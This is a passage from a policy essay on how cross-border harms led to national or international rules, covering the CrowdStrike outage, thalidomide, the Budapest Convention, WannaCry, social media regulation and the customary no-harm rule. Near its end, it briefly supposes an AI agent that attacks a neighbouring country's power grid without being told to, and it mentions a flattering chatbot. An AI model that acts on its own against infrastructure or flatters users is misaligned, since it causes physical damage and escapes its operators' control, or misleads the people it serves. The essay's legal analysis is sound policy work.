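Most estimates of the CrowdStrike outage's cost come from companies that insure or model computer risks. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated direct losses among the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Of the modeling firms, Kovrr estimated the cost to Britain and CyberCube the cost to insurers. Delta Air Lines reported its own losses to investors.

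| What the estimate covers | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune 500 health companies | $1.94 billion | Parametrix |
| Fortune 500 banks | $1.15 billion | Parametrix |
| Fortune 500 airlines | $0.86 billion | Parametrix |
| The whole Fortune 500, except Microsoft | $5.4 billion | Parametrix |
| Delta alone | About $0.5 billion | Delta |
| The British economy | £1.7–2.3 billion | Kovrr |
| Cyber insurers worldwide | $0.4–1.5 billion | CyberCube |

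These figures overlap, so they cannot be added together. They also come mostly from models that the firms built within days of the outage. Delta's figure is more than half of Parametrix's estimate for all the large American airlines. Both figures could be right, because Delta took much longer to recover than its rivals and cancelled about 7,000 flights, but the sector's losses may also have been higher than Parametrix estimated. No comparable estimate breaks down the damage by country.

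### Hearings, lawsuits and a safer Windows

A committee of the US House of Representatives questioned a senior CrowdStrike executive, Adam Meyers, in September 2024, and he repeated the company's apology. Delta sued CrowdStrike the following month, and a Georgia judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. The US government also investigated Delta's treatment of its passengers but has since dropped the matter (iTnews, *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*).

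Some disputes over the outage were still going on two years later. According to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026), United is suing Homesite over a $5 million share of its losses and says that its seven other insurers paid. Homesite has told the court that others have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. These cases are about who pays for the 2024 outage, and they affect future outages only if the prospect of paying makes software companies more careful.

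The changes most likely to prevent another outage came from companies. CrowdStrike began releasing the kind of file that caused the outage in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them. Microsoft added a way to remotely repair Windows machines that cannot start, and required its partner security companies to release updates gradually. In 2025 it began testing a version of Windows in which security programs can run outside the kernel.

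Microsoft had partly blamed European regulators. It said a 2009 understanding with the European Commission obliged it to give rival security companies the same access to Windows that its own products had. The Commission replied that Microsoft had never raised a security concern about this. Whoever was right, Microsoft could make Windows safer in every country without any government's agreement, much as OpenAI could withdraw its flattering chatbot.

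### Rules that were already on their way

Several European and British rules on important technology suppliers took effect after the outage but were not responses to it, because work on all of them had begun earlier.

| Rule | Before 19 July 2024 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act, for finance | Adopted in December 2022 | Applied from January 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, for digital products | Proposed in 2022, approved by the European Parliament in March 2024 | In force from December 2024, with duties phased in |
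| British rules on critical suppliers to finance | Law passed in June 2023, draft rules published that December | In force from January 2025 |
| British Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Announced on 17 July 2024 | Introduced in Parliament in November 2025 |

The British government announced its bill two days before the outage. The outage may have made such rules easier to defend or enforce, but there is little sign that it changed their content. In November 2025, European regulators named the first 19 technology companies they would supervise directly because of their importance to finance, and CrowdStrike was not among them. Britain's Treasury had not named any by January 2026, when a parliamentary committee criticised the delay.

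International cooperation has been modest. The Basel Committee, which writes the capital standards for banks, began consulting on principles for managing suppliers ten days before the outage. In January 2026, European and British financial regulators agreed to share information about the suppliers they supervise. Both steps concern finance, where regulators already had international forums. No international body has comparable responsibility for the software that airlines and hospitals use.

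### Why thalidomide led to more

| | Thalidomide | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | Over 10,000 children with severe birth defects, many of whom died | Billions of dollars in losses, no confirmed deaths |
| **Visibility** | Four years on sale before doctors identified the cause | Obvious at once, and explained within hours |
| **Repair** | Withdrawal prevented new cases but could not undo the damage | Most machines working again within ten days |
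| **A body able to act** | The WHO, for almost every country | Financial regulators, but nobody for software in general |
| **New national law** | Strict approval laws in many countries | None clearly due to the outage |
| **New international rules** | A European directive and a voluntary WHO programme | Limited cooperation in finance |

Severity is the simplest explanation. Parents of disabled children kept reminding people what had gone wrong, while most travellers forgot the outage once they got home. But the other differences would predict the same outcome, so two cases cannot show how much each difference mattered.

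Shared information was also more valuable in the thalidomide case. Warnings from abroad could have saved children in Canada and Japan, but the CrowdStrike file did most of its damage in little over an hour, too quickly for warnings to help much. CrowdStrike could have prevented most of that damage on its own by testing the file and releasing it gradually. On the common-mode view, governments therefore had much less to gain from cooperating after the outage than after thalidomide, even leaving aside how many people were hurt.

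The comparison is also slightly skewed because the outage is more recent. By March 1964, two years and four months after the German withdrawal of thalidomide, governments had passed some national laws and the WHO's assembly had asked for reports. The European directive came ten months later, and the monitoring programme four years later. More may still follow from the CrowdStrike outage, although the pressure for it seems to have faded.

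Judging by these two cases, common-mode harm can produce binding rules within countries and within a bloc whose members already make law together. Worldwide, it has produced voluntary reporting and technical guidelines. The common-mode view predicts such rules, but Three Mile Island led to similar ones, so they don't favor this view over its rivals. Thalidomide is stronger evidence against the idea that harm inside each country brings only national law.

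European states signed a treaty on common quality standards for medicines in 1964, and another in 1970 let countries rely on each other's factory inspections. Neither would have stopped thalidomide, because the drug caused deformities even when the tablets were pure and the factory was well run. Victims' difficulty in proving that a company was at fault also encouraged attempts to change liability law. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on product liability in 1977 that needed only three ratifications, but it never took effect. In 1985 the European Community adopted a directive that required every member state to make producers liable for defective products without proof of fault.

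## The ILOVEYOU worm and the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime

Unlike the CrowdStrike outage, which was an accident, the ILOVEYOU worm was a deliberate attack. The worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, spread from the Philippines around the world on 4 May 2000. Governments signed the first treaty on computer crime in Budapest eighteen months later. Negotiators had already been working on the text for three years when the worm appeared, so its spread across borders did not start the treaty process.

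### One day in May

The worm arrived in an email that looked like a love letter from someone the recipient knew, and it sent itself to the contacts of anyone who opened it. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Brock, 2000), testimony from the US Congress's audit office, lists the British Parliament, Belgium's banking system and the carmaker Ford among the victims. The US health department received about 3 million copies, and some of its offices had email trouble for up to six days.

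Asian offices were dealing with the worm while most Americans were asleep, but warnings were slow to reach US agencies. Of 20 agencies that Brock's team contacted, 12 first heard about the worm from their own users, one from colleagues in Europe, and only two from the government centre responsible for alerting them.

Nobody knows what the attack cost. Early estimates ranged from $100 million to over $10 billion, and Brock declined to endorse any of them. Lost working time is hard to price, and companies tend to hide their losses. The number of victims is also uncertain. Nextgov's *Love bloomed amid bureacracy* (2000) reported in May that the worm had infected 47 million computers. In August, Nextgov's *Love bug charges dropped* (2000) reported that it had reached 84 million users but affected only 2.5 to 3 million. If the lower figure is right, $10 billion in damage would come to over $3,000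 per victim, which seems high for a problem that most of the US agencies cleared up within a day or so.

### A suspect but no suitable law

Investigators soon traced the worm to an apartment in Manila. Their main suspect was Onel de Guzman, a 23-year-old former computer student. The Philippines had no law against computer crime, so investigators charged him with theft and with breaking a law that normally covers credit card fraud.

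The Philippine justice department dropped the charges in August. It ruled that the credit card law did not apply to hacking and that there was not enough evidence of theft, according to CBS News. The lack of a law against hacking was therefore not the only weakness in the case, although prosecutors would probably not have tried a theft charge if a better one had been available.

The Philippines passed a law against hacking in mid-June, about six weeks after the attack, but could not apply it to earlier acts. The bill had been before the country's Congress for four years, according to *Philippines / Cyber Law* (Cutler, 2000). So the quickest legal result of this cross-border harm was a national law in the source state, even though most of the damage was abroad. The economic model can explain this, because the Philippines gave up very little by passing the law.

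### Dual criminality

States usually extradite a suspect only if the act is a crime in both countries, and many apply the same test before they search for evidence on another state's behalf. This requirement, called dual criminality, protects people from punishment abroad for something legal at home, such as criticising a foreign government.

With computer crime, the same rule lets one state without a suitable law shelter attackers from all the others. Suppose 40 states outlaw worms and a 41st does not. Someone in the 41st can attack computers in all 40, but the local police have no crime to investigate and the local courts have no grounds for extradition. Harsher penalties in the 40 states can't solve this weakest-link problem.

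Investigators knew about this gap long before 2000. In 1992, American officials tried to catch Swiss hackers who were attacking a supercomputer centre in San Diego, but failed because the hackers had not broken Swiss law, according to News On 6. Martha Stansell-Gamm, who negotiated the Budapest treaty for the United States, recalls similar cases in the Council of Europe's anniversary edition of the *Convention on Cybercrime*. When her office sought help from foreign police in the early 1990s, the officers often asked, "Is that a crime?" Some decided that the act was close enough to fraud or criminal damage. Others promised to reply, and investigators lost the trail.

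### What the worm changed

The treaty grew out of two non-binding recommendations by the Council of Europe. Peter Csonka, the negotiating committee's secretary, recalls that the plan for a treaty took shape over a drink in a Dutch law professor's garden in the summer of 1996.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1989 and 1995 | Recommendations on computer crimes and how to investigate them |
| April 1997 | Treaty negotiations begin |
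| December 1999 | Negotiators miss their first deadline and get another year |
| 27 April 2000 | The Council of Europe publishes a draft |
| 4 May 2000 | The worm spreads |
| June 2000 | Justice ministers urge negotiators to finish by the end of the year |
| November 2001 | The treaty opens for signature |

By the time of the attack, the committee and its drafting group had held 18 of their 25 meetings. The Council of Europe's *Draft Convention on Cyber-crime* (2000), dated nine days before the worm, already included rules on extradition and required states to outlaw damaging data and seriously hindering a computer system, the offences that best fit ILOVEYOU. Later changes mostly addressed other concerns. Negotiators settled the rules on intercepting messages, which the draft had left open, and added an article on safeguards for human rights.

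The worm did not bring the signing forward either. In *Crime in Cyberspace* (2000), the press release that accompanied the draft, the Council of Europe expected the treaty to open for signature as early as autumn 2001, and it opened that November. The press release also shows that negotiators did not need the worm as an example, because they could already point to recent attacks on Amazon and other commercial websites.

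There is some evidence that the worm helped win support for the treaty. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) cites the recent worldwide spread of viruses as proof that computer crime crosses borders. *Fighting Cybercrime* (DiGregory, 2000) records that a US Justice Department official cited the worm in September 2000 when speaking to members of the European Parliament about the need for cooperation. The justice ministers' appeal in June is weaker evidence, because their resolution, in the Council of Europe's *23rd Conference of European Ministers of Justice* (2000), does not mention the worm, and the negotiators already had the end-of-year deadline it urged.

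Donald Piragoff, a Canadian negotiator, says the Budapest Convention was "not a quick reaction" and traces it to a 1983 OECD study. The dates support him, although negotiators have a reason to stress their own foresight. The worm may still have made governments more eager to sign or ratify the treaty, an effect that would not show in its text. After Chernobyl, by contrast, negotiators turned existing guidelines into treaties that governments had previously been unwilling to make.

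This history still gives the spillover view some support. The committee that proposed the treaty in 1996 argued that these crimes crossed borders while police powers ended at national borders, and that only a binding agreement would be effective enough. Governments were responding to a harm they expected to grow rather than to a single disaster, which is consistent with the economic model.

### What the convention requires

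Members of the Budapest Convention must outlaw nine kinds of offence, including breaking into computers, damaging data, computer fraud and distributing child sexual abuse images. They must also give their police powers such as ordering a company to preserve data before someone deletes it. These powers apply to electronic evidence of any crime. Betty Shave, an American negotiator of the convention, recalls a foreign murder case in which the suspect had researched the method online and the record of the searches was in the United States.

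Third, members must help each other. Each keeps a contact point available 24 hours a day for urgent requests. A state that refuses to extradite a suspect only because they are its citizen must pass the case to its own prosecutors if the requesting state asks.

The convention keeps the dual criminality requirement but makes it easier to meet, mainly by obliging states to outlaw the same acts. States that do so will usually pass the test. Where a state does insist on dual criminality, it may not refuse help just because its law gives the offence a different name or category. In a 2001 debate recorded in the Council of Europe's *Draft convention against cyber crime* (2001), a Dutch parliamentarian said that this would cause occasional problems, because one country might treat as trivial what another considered very serious.

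The Philippines joined the Budapest Convention in 2018. If it had been a member in May 2000 and had met the convention's requirements, prosecutors would have had a suitable charge.

### Who joined and who refused

The convention had 82 members in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States helped negotiate it, although they do not belong to the Council of Europe.

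Negotiators particularly wanted the United States to join because so much of the world's data was there, and they changed the treaty to make that easier. Many European countries wanted to outlaw racist propaganda online, but the American constitution's protection of free speech would have made it hard for the United States to join a treaty with such a ban. The Council's parliamentary assembly voted down a French-led amendment on racist propaganda, and states that wanted the ban adopted it in a separate protocol in 2003. The third view, which stresses bargaining power, explains this compromise better than spillover does, since racist material crosses borders as easily as a worm.

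The convention has also influenced countries that never joined. About 85% of states have drawn on it when writing their own laws, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. That figure comes from the Council of Europe, which runs the treaty, and it includes states that borrowed only a concept or two. Still, it suggests that countries copied these rules without being obliged to, much as they copied the rules on bank capital.

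Russia took part in the negotiations but did not join the convention. It objects to a clause that lets police obtain data stored in another member state without asking that state's government, as long as someone with the legal authority to disclose the data consents. China is neither a member nor an observer and backed Russian efforts to write a different treaty at the United Nations, according to EU Cyber Direct, a European research project.

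In 2019 Russia and 17 other states proposed the committee that drafted the UN treaty, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. No single attack prompted the proposal, and much of the argument since has been about which states' definition of computer crime the treaty should adopt. Russia wanted it to cover "extremism" and "discrediting the authorities" but got a text about offences such as hacking and fraud, according to the news site Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism,' 'subversion'*. The disagreement shows why states are reluctant to give up dual criminality altogether, since without it they could have to help foreign police pursue a government's critics.

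The UN Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. By early October 2026, 95 states had signed it, according to a Russian official quoted in Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026). Signing does not bind a state, and the convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The Russian government was due to send the convention to parliament by the end of 2026 and planned to ratify it with reservations.

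The UN Cybercrime Convention's supporters have yet to agree on how it will work. In January 2026, governments failed to settle the rules for its meetings, mainly because they disagreed about the role of non-governmental groups. In *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, Anjum and Abdalla (2026) still described the treaty as untested in late November. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider negotiating an additional protocol. In *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, Propp (2026) sees this as a new chance for Russia to promote control of information.

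### WannaCry

In May 2017 a worm called WannaCry locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, according to Chatham House, and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The estimated cost worldwide was about $8 billion. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but very little international law followed.

Chatham House blames the fact that no institution had authority over such attacks or plans for handling them. This fairly describes the emergency response but overlooks the Budapest Convention, which already covered the crime itself. As with Fukushima, earlier treaties had left less for a new one to cover.

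The convention was little use against WannaCry because it depends on governments wanting to catch the criminals. Investigators attributed the attack to a group linked to North Korea, which is not a party to the convention and is unlikely to hand over people who may have been working for it. The United States charged a North Korean programmer in 2018 but has not been able to put him on trial. ILOVEYOU, by contrast, exposed a gap in Philippine law that the government was willing to close.

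### Criminals and faulty products

Both worms did so much damage partly because many organisations used the same software. ILOVEYOU harmed only Windows users, and Brock reports that seven of the 20 US agencies escaped widespread infection, largely because they used a different email program. WannaCry exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed the update. Each attack therefore combined spillover from a crime with common-mode harm from a product.

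The Budapest Convention deals only with the crime and does not require software companies to make safer products or hospitals to install updates. The article that comes closest to regulating products concerns hacking tools, and even that drew complaints that it might outlaw academic research and security firms' work. Shave recalls that negotiators rewrote it to make clear how little it covered.

States had good reasons to concentrate on criminals. A government can choose its hospitals' software on its own, but it needs foreign help to arrest someone in Manila. Outlawing worms also threatens no legitimate industry, whereas software safety rules would have fallen heavily on American companies. The United States would probably have resisted such rules, and the negotiators badly wanted it to join. The EU later regulated the security of digital products through regional law.

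Governments may likewise find it easier to agree about people who misuse AI than about AI products that fail on their own. The convention already covers some misuse, because its drafters avoided tying the offences to particular technologies. Breaking into a computer is the same crime with or without an AI tool. But the offences require intent. If a medical chatbot mistakenly gives patients in thirty countries the wrong advice, nobody has committed an offence under the convention, so its extradition rules don't apply.

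## Why social media harms led to national and regional law

The Budapest Convention commits states to pursue computer criminals, but no treaty sets out what social media companies must do about harmful posts, even though such posts cross borders every day. Governments have responded mainly with their own laws, and those with larger markets have made foreign companies obey them, at least in part.

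### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. By March 2018, more than 650,000 had fled to Bangladesh, according to the Burmese news organisation DVB. Marzuki Darusman, chair of a UN fact-finding mission, said that month that social media had played a "determining role".

The mission's report in August 2018 was more cautious. It described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet (Euronews, 2018). The mission found the company's response slow and ineffective, and called for an independent study of how far posts had led to violence. Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) points out that the mission also described decades of discrimination, so Facebook spread hatred that already existed.

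*Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), a UN study by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, examined 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017. It found clear evidence that Myanmar's military had secretly organised the hate speech campaign, according to Prothom Alo's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech*.

Although Facebook is American, most of this harm was contained within Myanmar, where people wrote the posts and the killings took place. It spilled over into Bangladesh, which had to shelter the refugees. Neither the domestic harm nor the spillover led to new international rules for platforms. The mission recommended that platforms in Myanmar base their moderation on international human rights law, according to Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*, but it had no power to make them do so. Facebook voluntarily banned the army's commander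 on the day the mission published its findings.

### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), a statement by one of Facebook's lawyers, says that fewer than 200 people watched it live and that the original had about 4,000 views before Facebook took it down. By then someone had put a copy on a file-sharing site.

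Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch shooting video in the first 24 hours, and blocked more than 1.2 million of them before anyone could see them. The other copies, up to 300,000 or about one in five, did appear. Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook’s New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting* gives the same figure. Sonderby did not say how many people watched these copies. Some users had altered the video or filmed it off a screen, which made it harder for software to recognise, and Facebook eventually shared more than 800 visually distinct versions with other companies.

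Two months later, New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, a voluntary pledge by governments and technology companies to stop terrorists from using the internet this way. The United States stayed out at first, citing free speech, and joined in 2021. Within three weeks of the attack, Australia had made it a crime for platforms to leave such videos up. A horrifying video that spread around the world therefore led to soft law internationally and binding law in one country, which counts against the idea that cross-border harm leads to treaties.

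### Four laws and how governments enforce them

Four broader laws now matter more than the Christchurch Call. All of them apply to companies based abroad.

| Law | Main duty | Companies covered | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's Network Enforcement Act, 2017 | Remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most others within a week | Social networks with over 2 million users in Germany | €50 million |
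| EU Digital Services Act (DSA), 2022 | Assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to children | Online platforms, with stricter duties for those that 10% of the EU's population visits monthly | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act, 2023 | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and protect children | Services with many British users or aimed at Britain | 10% of worldwide revenue, or £18 million if that is more |
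| Australia's minimum age, in force since December 2025 | Take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts | Social media platforms available in Australia | A$49.5 million, since doubled |

Governments passed these laws mostly because of domestic concerns. Germany's parliament approved its act two months before the Myanmar army's campaign began, and Britain had promised legislation the year before the Christchurch attack. Australia set its age limit because of concern about young people's health.

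Germany fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 under its Network Enforcement Act for under-reporting the complaints it received. The EU's Digital Services Act largely replaced that national law in 2024.

The European Commission issued its first DSA fine in December 2025, against X, for €120 million, mainly for misleading users about which accounts it had verified and for withholding data from researchers. In 2026 it fined two Chinese marketplaces. Temu was fined €200 million and later agreed to change its practices, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). AliExpress was fined a record €550 million for failing to stop sales of counterfeit and unsafe products, according to Stan's *AliExpress fine* (2026).

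Cases about harm to social media users have moved more slowly. In July the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive use, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. On 3 December it reached a second preliminary finding about scam advertisements, some of which use AI-generated images of public figures. The proceedings behind that finding began in April 2024, and Meta can still contest it (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

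Britain has had trouble collecting its fines. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to Parliament from the regulator Ofcom, Griffiths (2026) reports 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. Most of Ofcom's early targets were small foreign services with no assets in Britain, some deliberately set up to be hard to pursue. Griffiths expects bigger companies to be more likely to pay. That may soon matter, because in October Ofcom began investigating whether Meta had properly assessed the risks of a new Instagram feature before launching it (Ofcom, 2026).

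A British study found that 85% of Australians aged 12 to 15 were still using social media three months after the country's age limit took effect (South China Morning Post, *Australia PM*, 2026). The government then doubled the maximum fine and gave the regulator power to demand companies' documents (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). In October a minister named five services that the regulator was preparing to take to court, though it had not yet filed a case (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026, drawing on the minister's interview with Bloomberg). Meta said in August that it had removed more than 750,000 accounts, and by December the total was 1,536,000 (The Straits Times, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, 2026). The threat of court may have helped increase removals, but the total doesn't show how many teenagers opened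 new accounts.

### Uncertain harm and disagreement about speech

Difficulty in measuring the harm also doesn't explain the missing treaty, because it didn't stop governments from passing laws of their own. The UN mission complained that Facebook could not supply figures on hate speech in Myanmar, and nobody knows what effect copies of the Christchurch video had on the people who saw them. But governments didn't know how much harm social media did in their own countries either, and they still legislated. The DSA even makes the largest platforms assess the risks themselves and open data to researchers. States can also make a treaty before measuring the harm, as they did with acid rain.

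Disagreement about speech is a better explanation, because national laws let each country apply its own definition of harm. Germany bans Holocaust denial, which the American constitution protects. Such disagreement also kept racist propaganda out of the main text of the Budapest Convention, and Russia's attempt to have the UN cybercrime treaty cover "extremism" shows why democracies would be wary of negotiating a common definition. Even an age limit can raise questions about free speech. Reddit is challenging Australia's age limit in the country's highest court, where a government lawyer defended it as a modest and justified curb on political expression.

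Disagreement about speech can't fully explain why social media harms led to national and regional law, because international rules are limited even where states agree. States agree about child sexual abuse images, but the Budapest Convention covers the crime and leaves platforms' duties to each state. Almost every government condemned the video of the Christchurch attack, but they agreed only on a voluntary pledge.

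### When a large market replaces a treaty

Governments with a large market also have less reason to seek a treaty because they can get much of what they want without one. Most big platforms, for example, would rather follow EU rules than lose access to the EU market. Companies may then apply those rules worldwide because this is cheaper or simpler than running separate versions of a product, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect."

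Suppose a safer design costs a social media company 10 a year. The EU, where the company earns 100, can insist on it. A country where the company earns 2 can't, because the company would rather leave. That country may still get the safer design if running a separate European version would cost the company more than using the safer design everywhere. If a separate version costs an extra 6 a year and the safer design would lose the company only 4 in revenue elsewhere, it will make the change everywhere. If the loss elsewhere would be 20, it will keep the old design outside Europe.

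Some companies have extended a regional law's protections to users elsewhere, while others have kept those users outside it. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Australia would no longer have a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which put them outside the law's reach.

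Social media is easier to divide by country than most products. A platform can hide a post in Germany while showing it in Texas, and Meta removes under-16s' accounts in Australia but not in Canada. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for the basic design of a service than for decisions about particular posts or users.

National and regional law also works only on companies that want access to the market. Ofcom's unpaid fines show how little power a regulator has over a small foreign website with no British assets. Some of these sites have blocked British users, which may satisfy the regulator but leaves the site unchanged for users in other countries.

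The DSA has begun to cover AI as well. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT's search service in Europe, and no other government had to agree to this.

### Pressure from Washington

The United States, the source state for most of the large platforms, has protected them. Since 1996 its law has shielded websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and more recently its government has threatened countries that regulate the platforms. In December 2025, weeks after the fine on X, it barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country.

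The dispute grew in July 2026, when American lawmakers urged President Trump to open a trade investigation into the DSA and a related competition law (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Within days, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the competition law. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and announced an investigation, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. He also threatened high tariffs. Yan Guangpu, a trade specialist quoted in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026), pointed out that such tariffs would mostly hurt European exporters outside the technology sector. Those exporters could then press their own governments to go easier on American platforms.

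The threats have not stopped the Commission from bringing cases against American companies. It issued its finding on Meta's scam advertisements more than four months later. But the DSA fines on Temu and AliExpress were much larger than the one on X. This may be because the Commission is wary of the US government, or because it is easier to prove that a marketplace sells unsafe toys than that an app is addictive.

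American resistance makes a strong treaty on platforms very unlikely for now, but it explains less well why there was no treaty earlier. The United States was friendlier to such efforts in 2021, when it joined the Christchurch Call, and governments still did not start negotiating one. By then the EU was already working on the DSA, so the governments with the most influence over platforms had the least need for an international agreement.

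Smaller markets have more reason to want international rules. Australia's communications minister told Bloomberg that she was building a coalition of countries to press the largest technology companies on child safety. The coalition would pool its members' market power, but so far it is only a plan.

### Who is left out

Myanmar had millions of Facebook users in 2017, but they brought the company little revenue. In early 2015, Facebook had two people who could review posts in Burmese. By 2018, after Germany threatened fines of up to €50 million, about 1,200 people were reviewing posts for Facebook at centres in Germany, though not all of them reviewed German posts.

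This complicates the common-mode view, which assumes that a company's fix will reach every country that uses its product. Facebook offered the same product in Berlin and Yangon, but its safeguards depended on staff who could read the local language, and it could hire them for one country without helping another. AI companies could likewise test a model thoroughly in English and German but barely in Burmese.

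European law doesn't fill this gap. Peers quotes the DSA's requirement that the largest platforms assess "systemic risks in the Union", so a company doesn't have to consider what its service might do in Myanmar. People there would benefit if the company changed its basic design everywhere, but not if it hired moderators for Europe.

A bigger market would not have been enough to protect the Rohingya, because the army that attacked them was also behind much of the propaganda. If Myanmar had had the power to fine Facebook, its rulers might have used it to silence the army's critics. A treaty that left each government to police platforms on its own territory would have had the same flaw. To help the Rohingya, a treaty would have had to place duties on Facebook wherever the company operated, or require the United States to do so. Bangladesh, which took in the refugees, had a strong interest in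 such a rule but little to offer the United States in return.

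## Whether existing international law covers AI harm that crosses a border

Bangladesh had little chance of getting a treaty that made the United States responsible for Facebook, but it may not have needed one. Under the no-harm rule, every state already has a duty to take care that activities under its control do not significantly damage other states. The rule is part of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. It applies only when damage reaches another country, so it depends on a border, as the hypothesis about treaties does. If the rule covers AI, a victim state could have a claim without a new treaty.

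### Fumes, mines and pulp mills

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and forests in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada paid for the damage, and the tribunal set limits on the smelter's emissions.

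In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and dozens of sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but in the Corfu Channel case the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. Under the ruling, a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

The Pulp Mills case arose when Uruguay authorised mills on the river it shares with Argentina. The court's 2010 judgment found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform and consult Argentina under a 1975 treaty, but not its duty to prevent pollution. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, explains that the court considered declaring the breach a sufficient remedy. The court also confirmed that Argentina had no right to veto the project.

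### What taking care means

A state breaks the no-harm rule by taking too little care, so damage abroad doesn't by itself prove a breach. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, calls this standard due diligence. If a government licenses AI developers, makes them test their models and inspects the results, it has probably met its duty even if a model still causes a blackout in a neighboring country. A government that knew of the same danger and did nothing would probably be in breach.

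The care a state must take rises with the danger and depends on what the state can afford, though every state needs at least a basic ability to monitor hazardous activities. A state cannot use weak national law as an excuse. During the American Civil War, private British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*, which attacked Union merchant ships. In the later arbitration, Britain argued that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take in domestic matters. The arbitrators objected that this overlooked a neutral state's duty to amend its laws when they were insufficient. A country with large AI companies likewise could not defend itself by pointing out that it had never passed an AI law.

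States occasionally admit regulatory failures. After the Sandoz fire polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry carefully enough.

### The articles of 2001

The International Law Commission set out the duty to prevent transboundary harm in 19 draft articles in 2001. The UN General Assembly took note of them, but as of 2015 the Commission's page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on them. The articles aren't binding in themselves, though lawyers use them as evidence of what customary law requires.

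The articles cover activities with a high probability of causing significant harm abroad or a low probability of causing a disaster there. Significant harm is more than detectable and has a real, measurable effect on something such as health, industry or property. If an AI model met this test, the source state would have to:

1. require its developer to obtain authorisation;
2. ensure that the risks, including those to other countries, had been assessed;
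3. notify the states likely to be affected and share the assessment;
4. consult them in good faith about how to prevent the harm.

Those states could not veto the model. If the two sides disagreed, there would be a compulsory inquiry into the facts, but not a compulsory ruling.

A duty to notify would be awkward to apply to a general-purpose model. Uruguay's mills threatened one neighbour, but a government about to authorise a powerful chatbot might have to notify almost every country. The duty would also apply before anything had gone wrong, whereas the 1986 nuclear convention requires a warning once an accident has happened.

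### Three AI failures and the word "physical"

The articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission left out damage from monetary and socio-economic policies to keep the subject manageable. Its commentary requires a physical link between the activity and the harm that follows from a law of nature.

Suppose one country uses an AI system to balance its electricity supply, and the system malfunctions and sends a surge across the border that burns out a neighbour's transformers. The articles clearly cover this. If an AI agent instead breaks into the neighbour's control system and destroys the same transformers, the damage is just as physical, but only data crossed the border. The source state could argue that running software lacks the "physical quality" the commentary also requires. The victim state could reply that the agent's commands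 led to the damage as mechanically as a surge would have.

It would also matter whether a person had decided to attack. In the commentary's example, a weapons stockpile is hazardous because it might explode by accident, not because someone might use the weapons in a war, which requires a further decision. An agent that attacks a grid without being told to is like the accidental explosion, while a model that criminals use for the same attack is more like the weapons used in war. The articles therefore seem to fit loss of control better than misuse.

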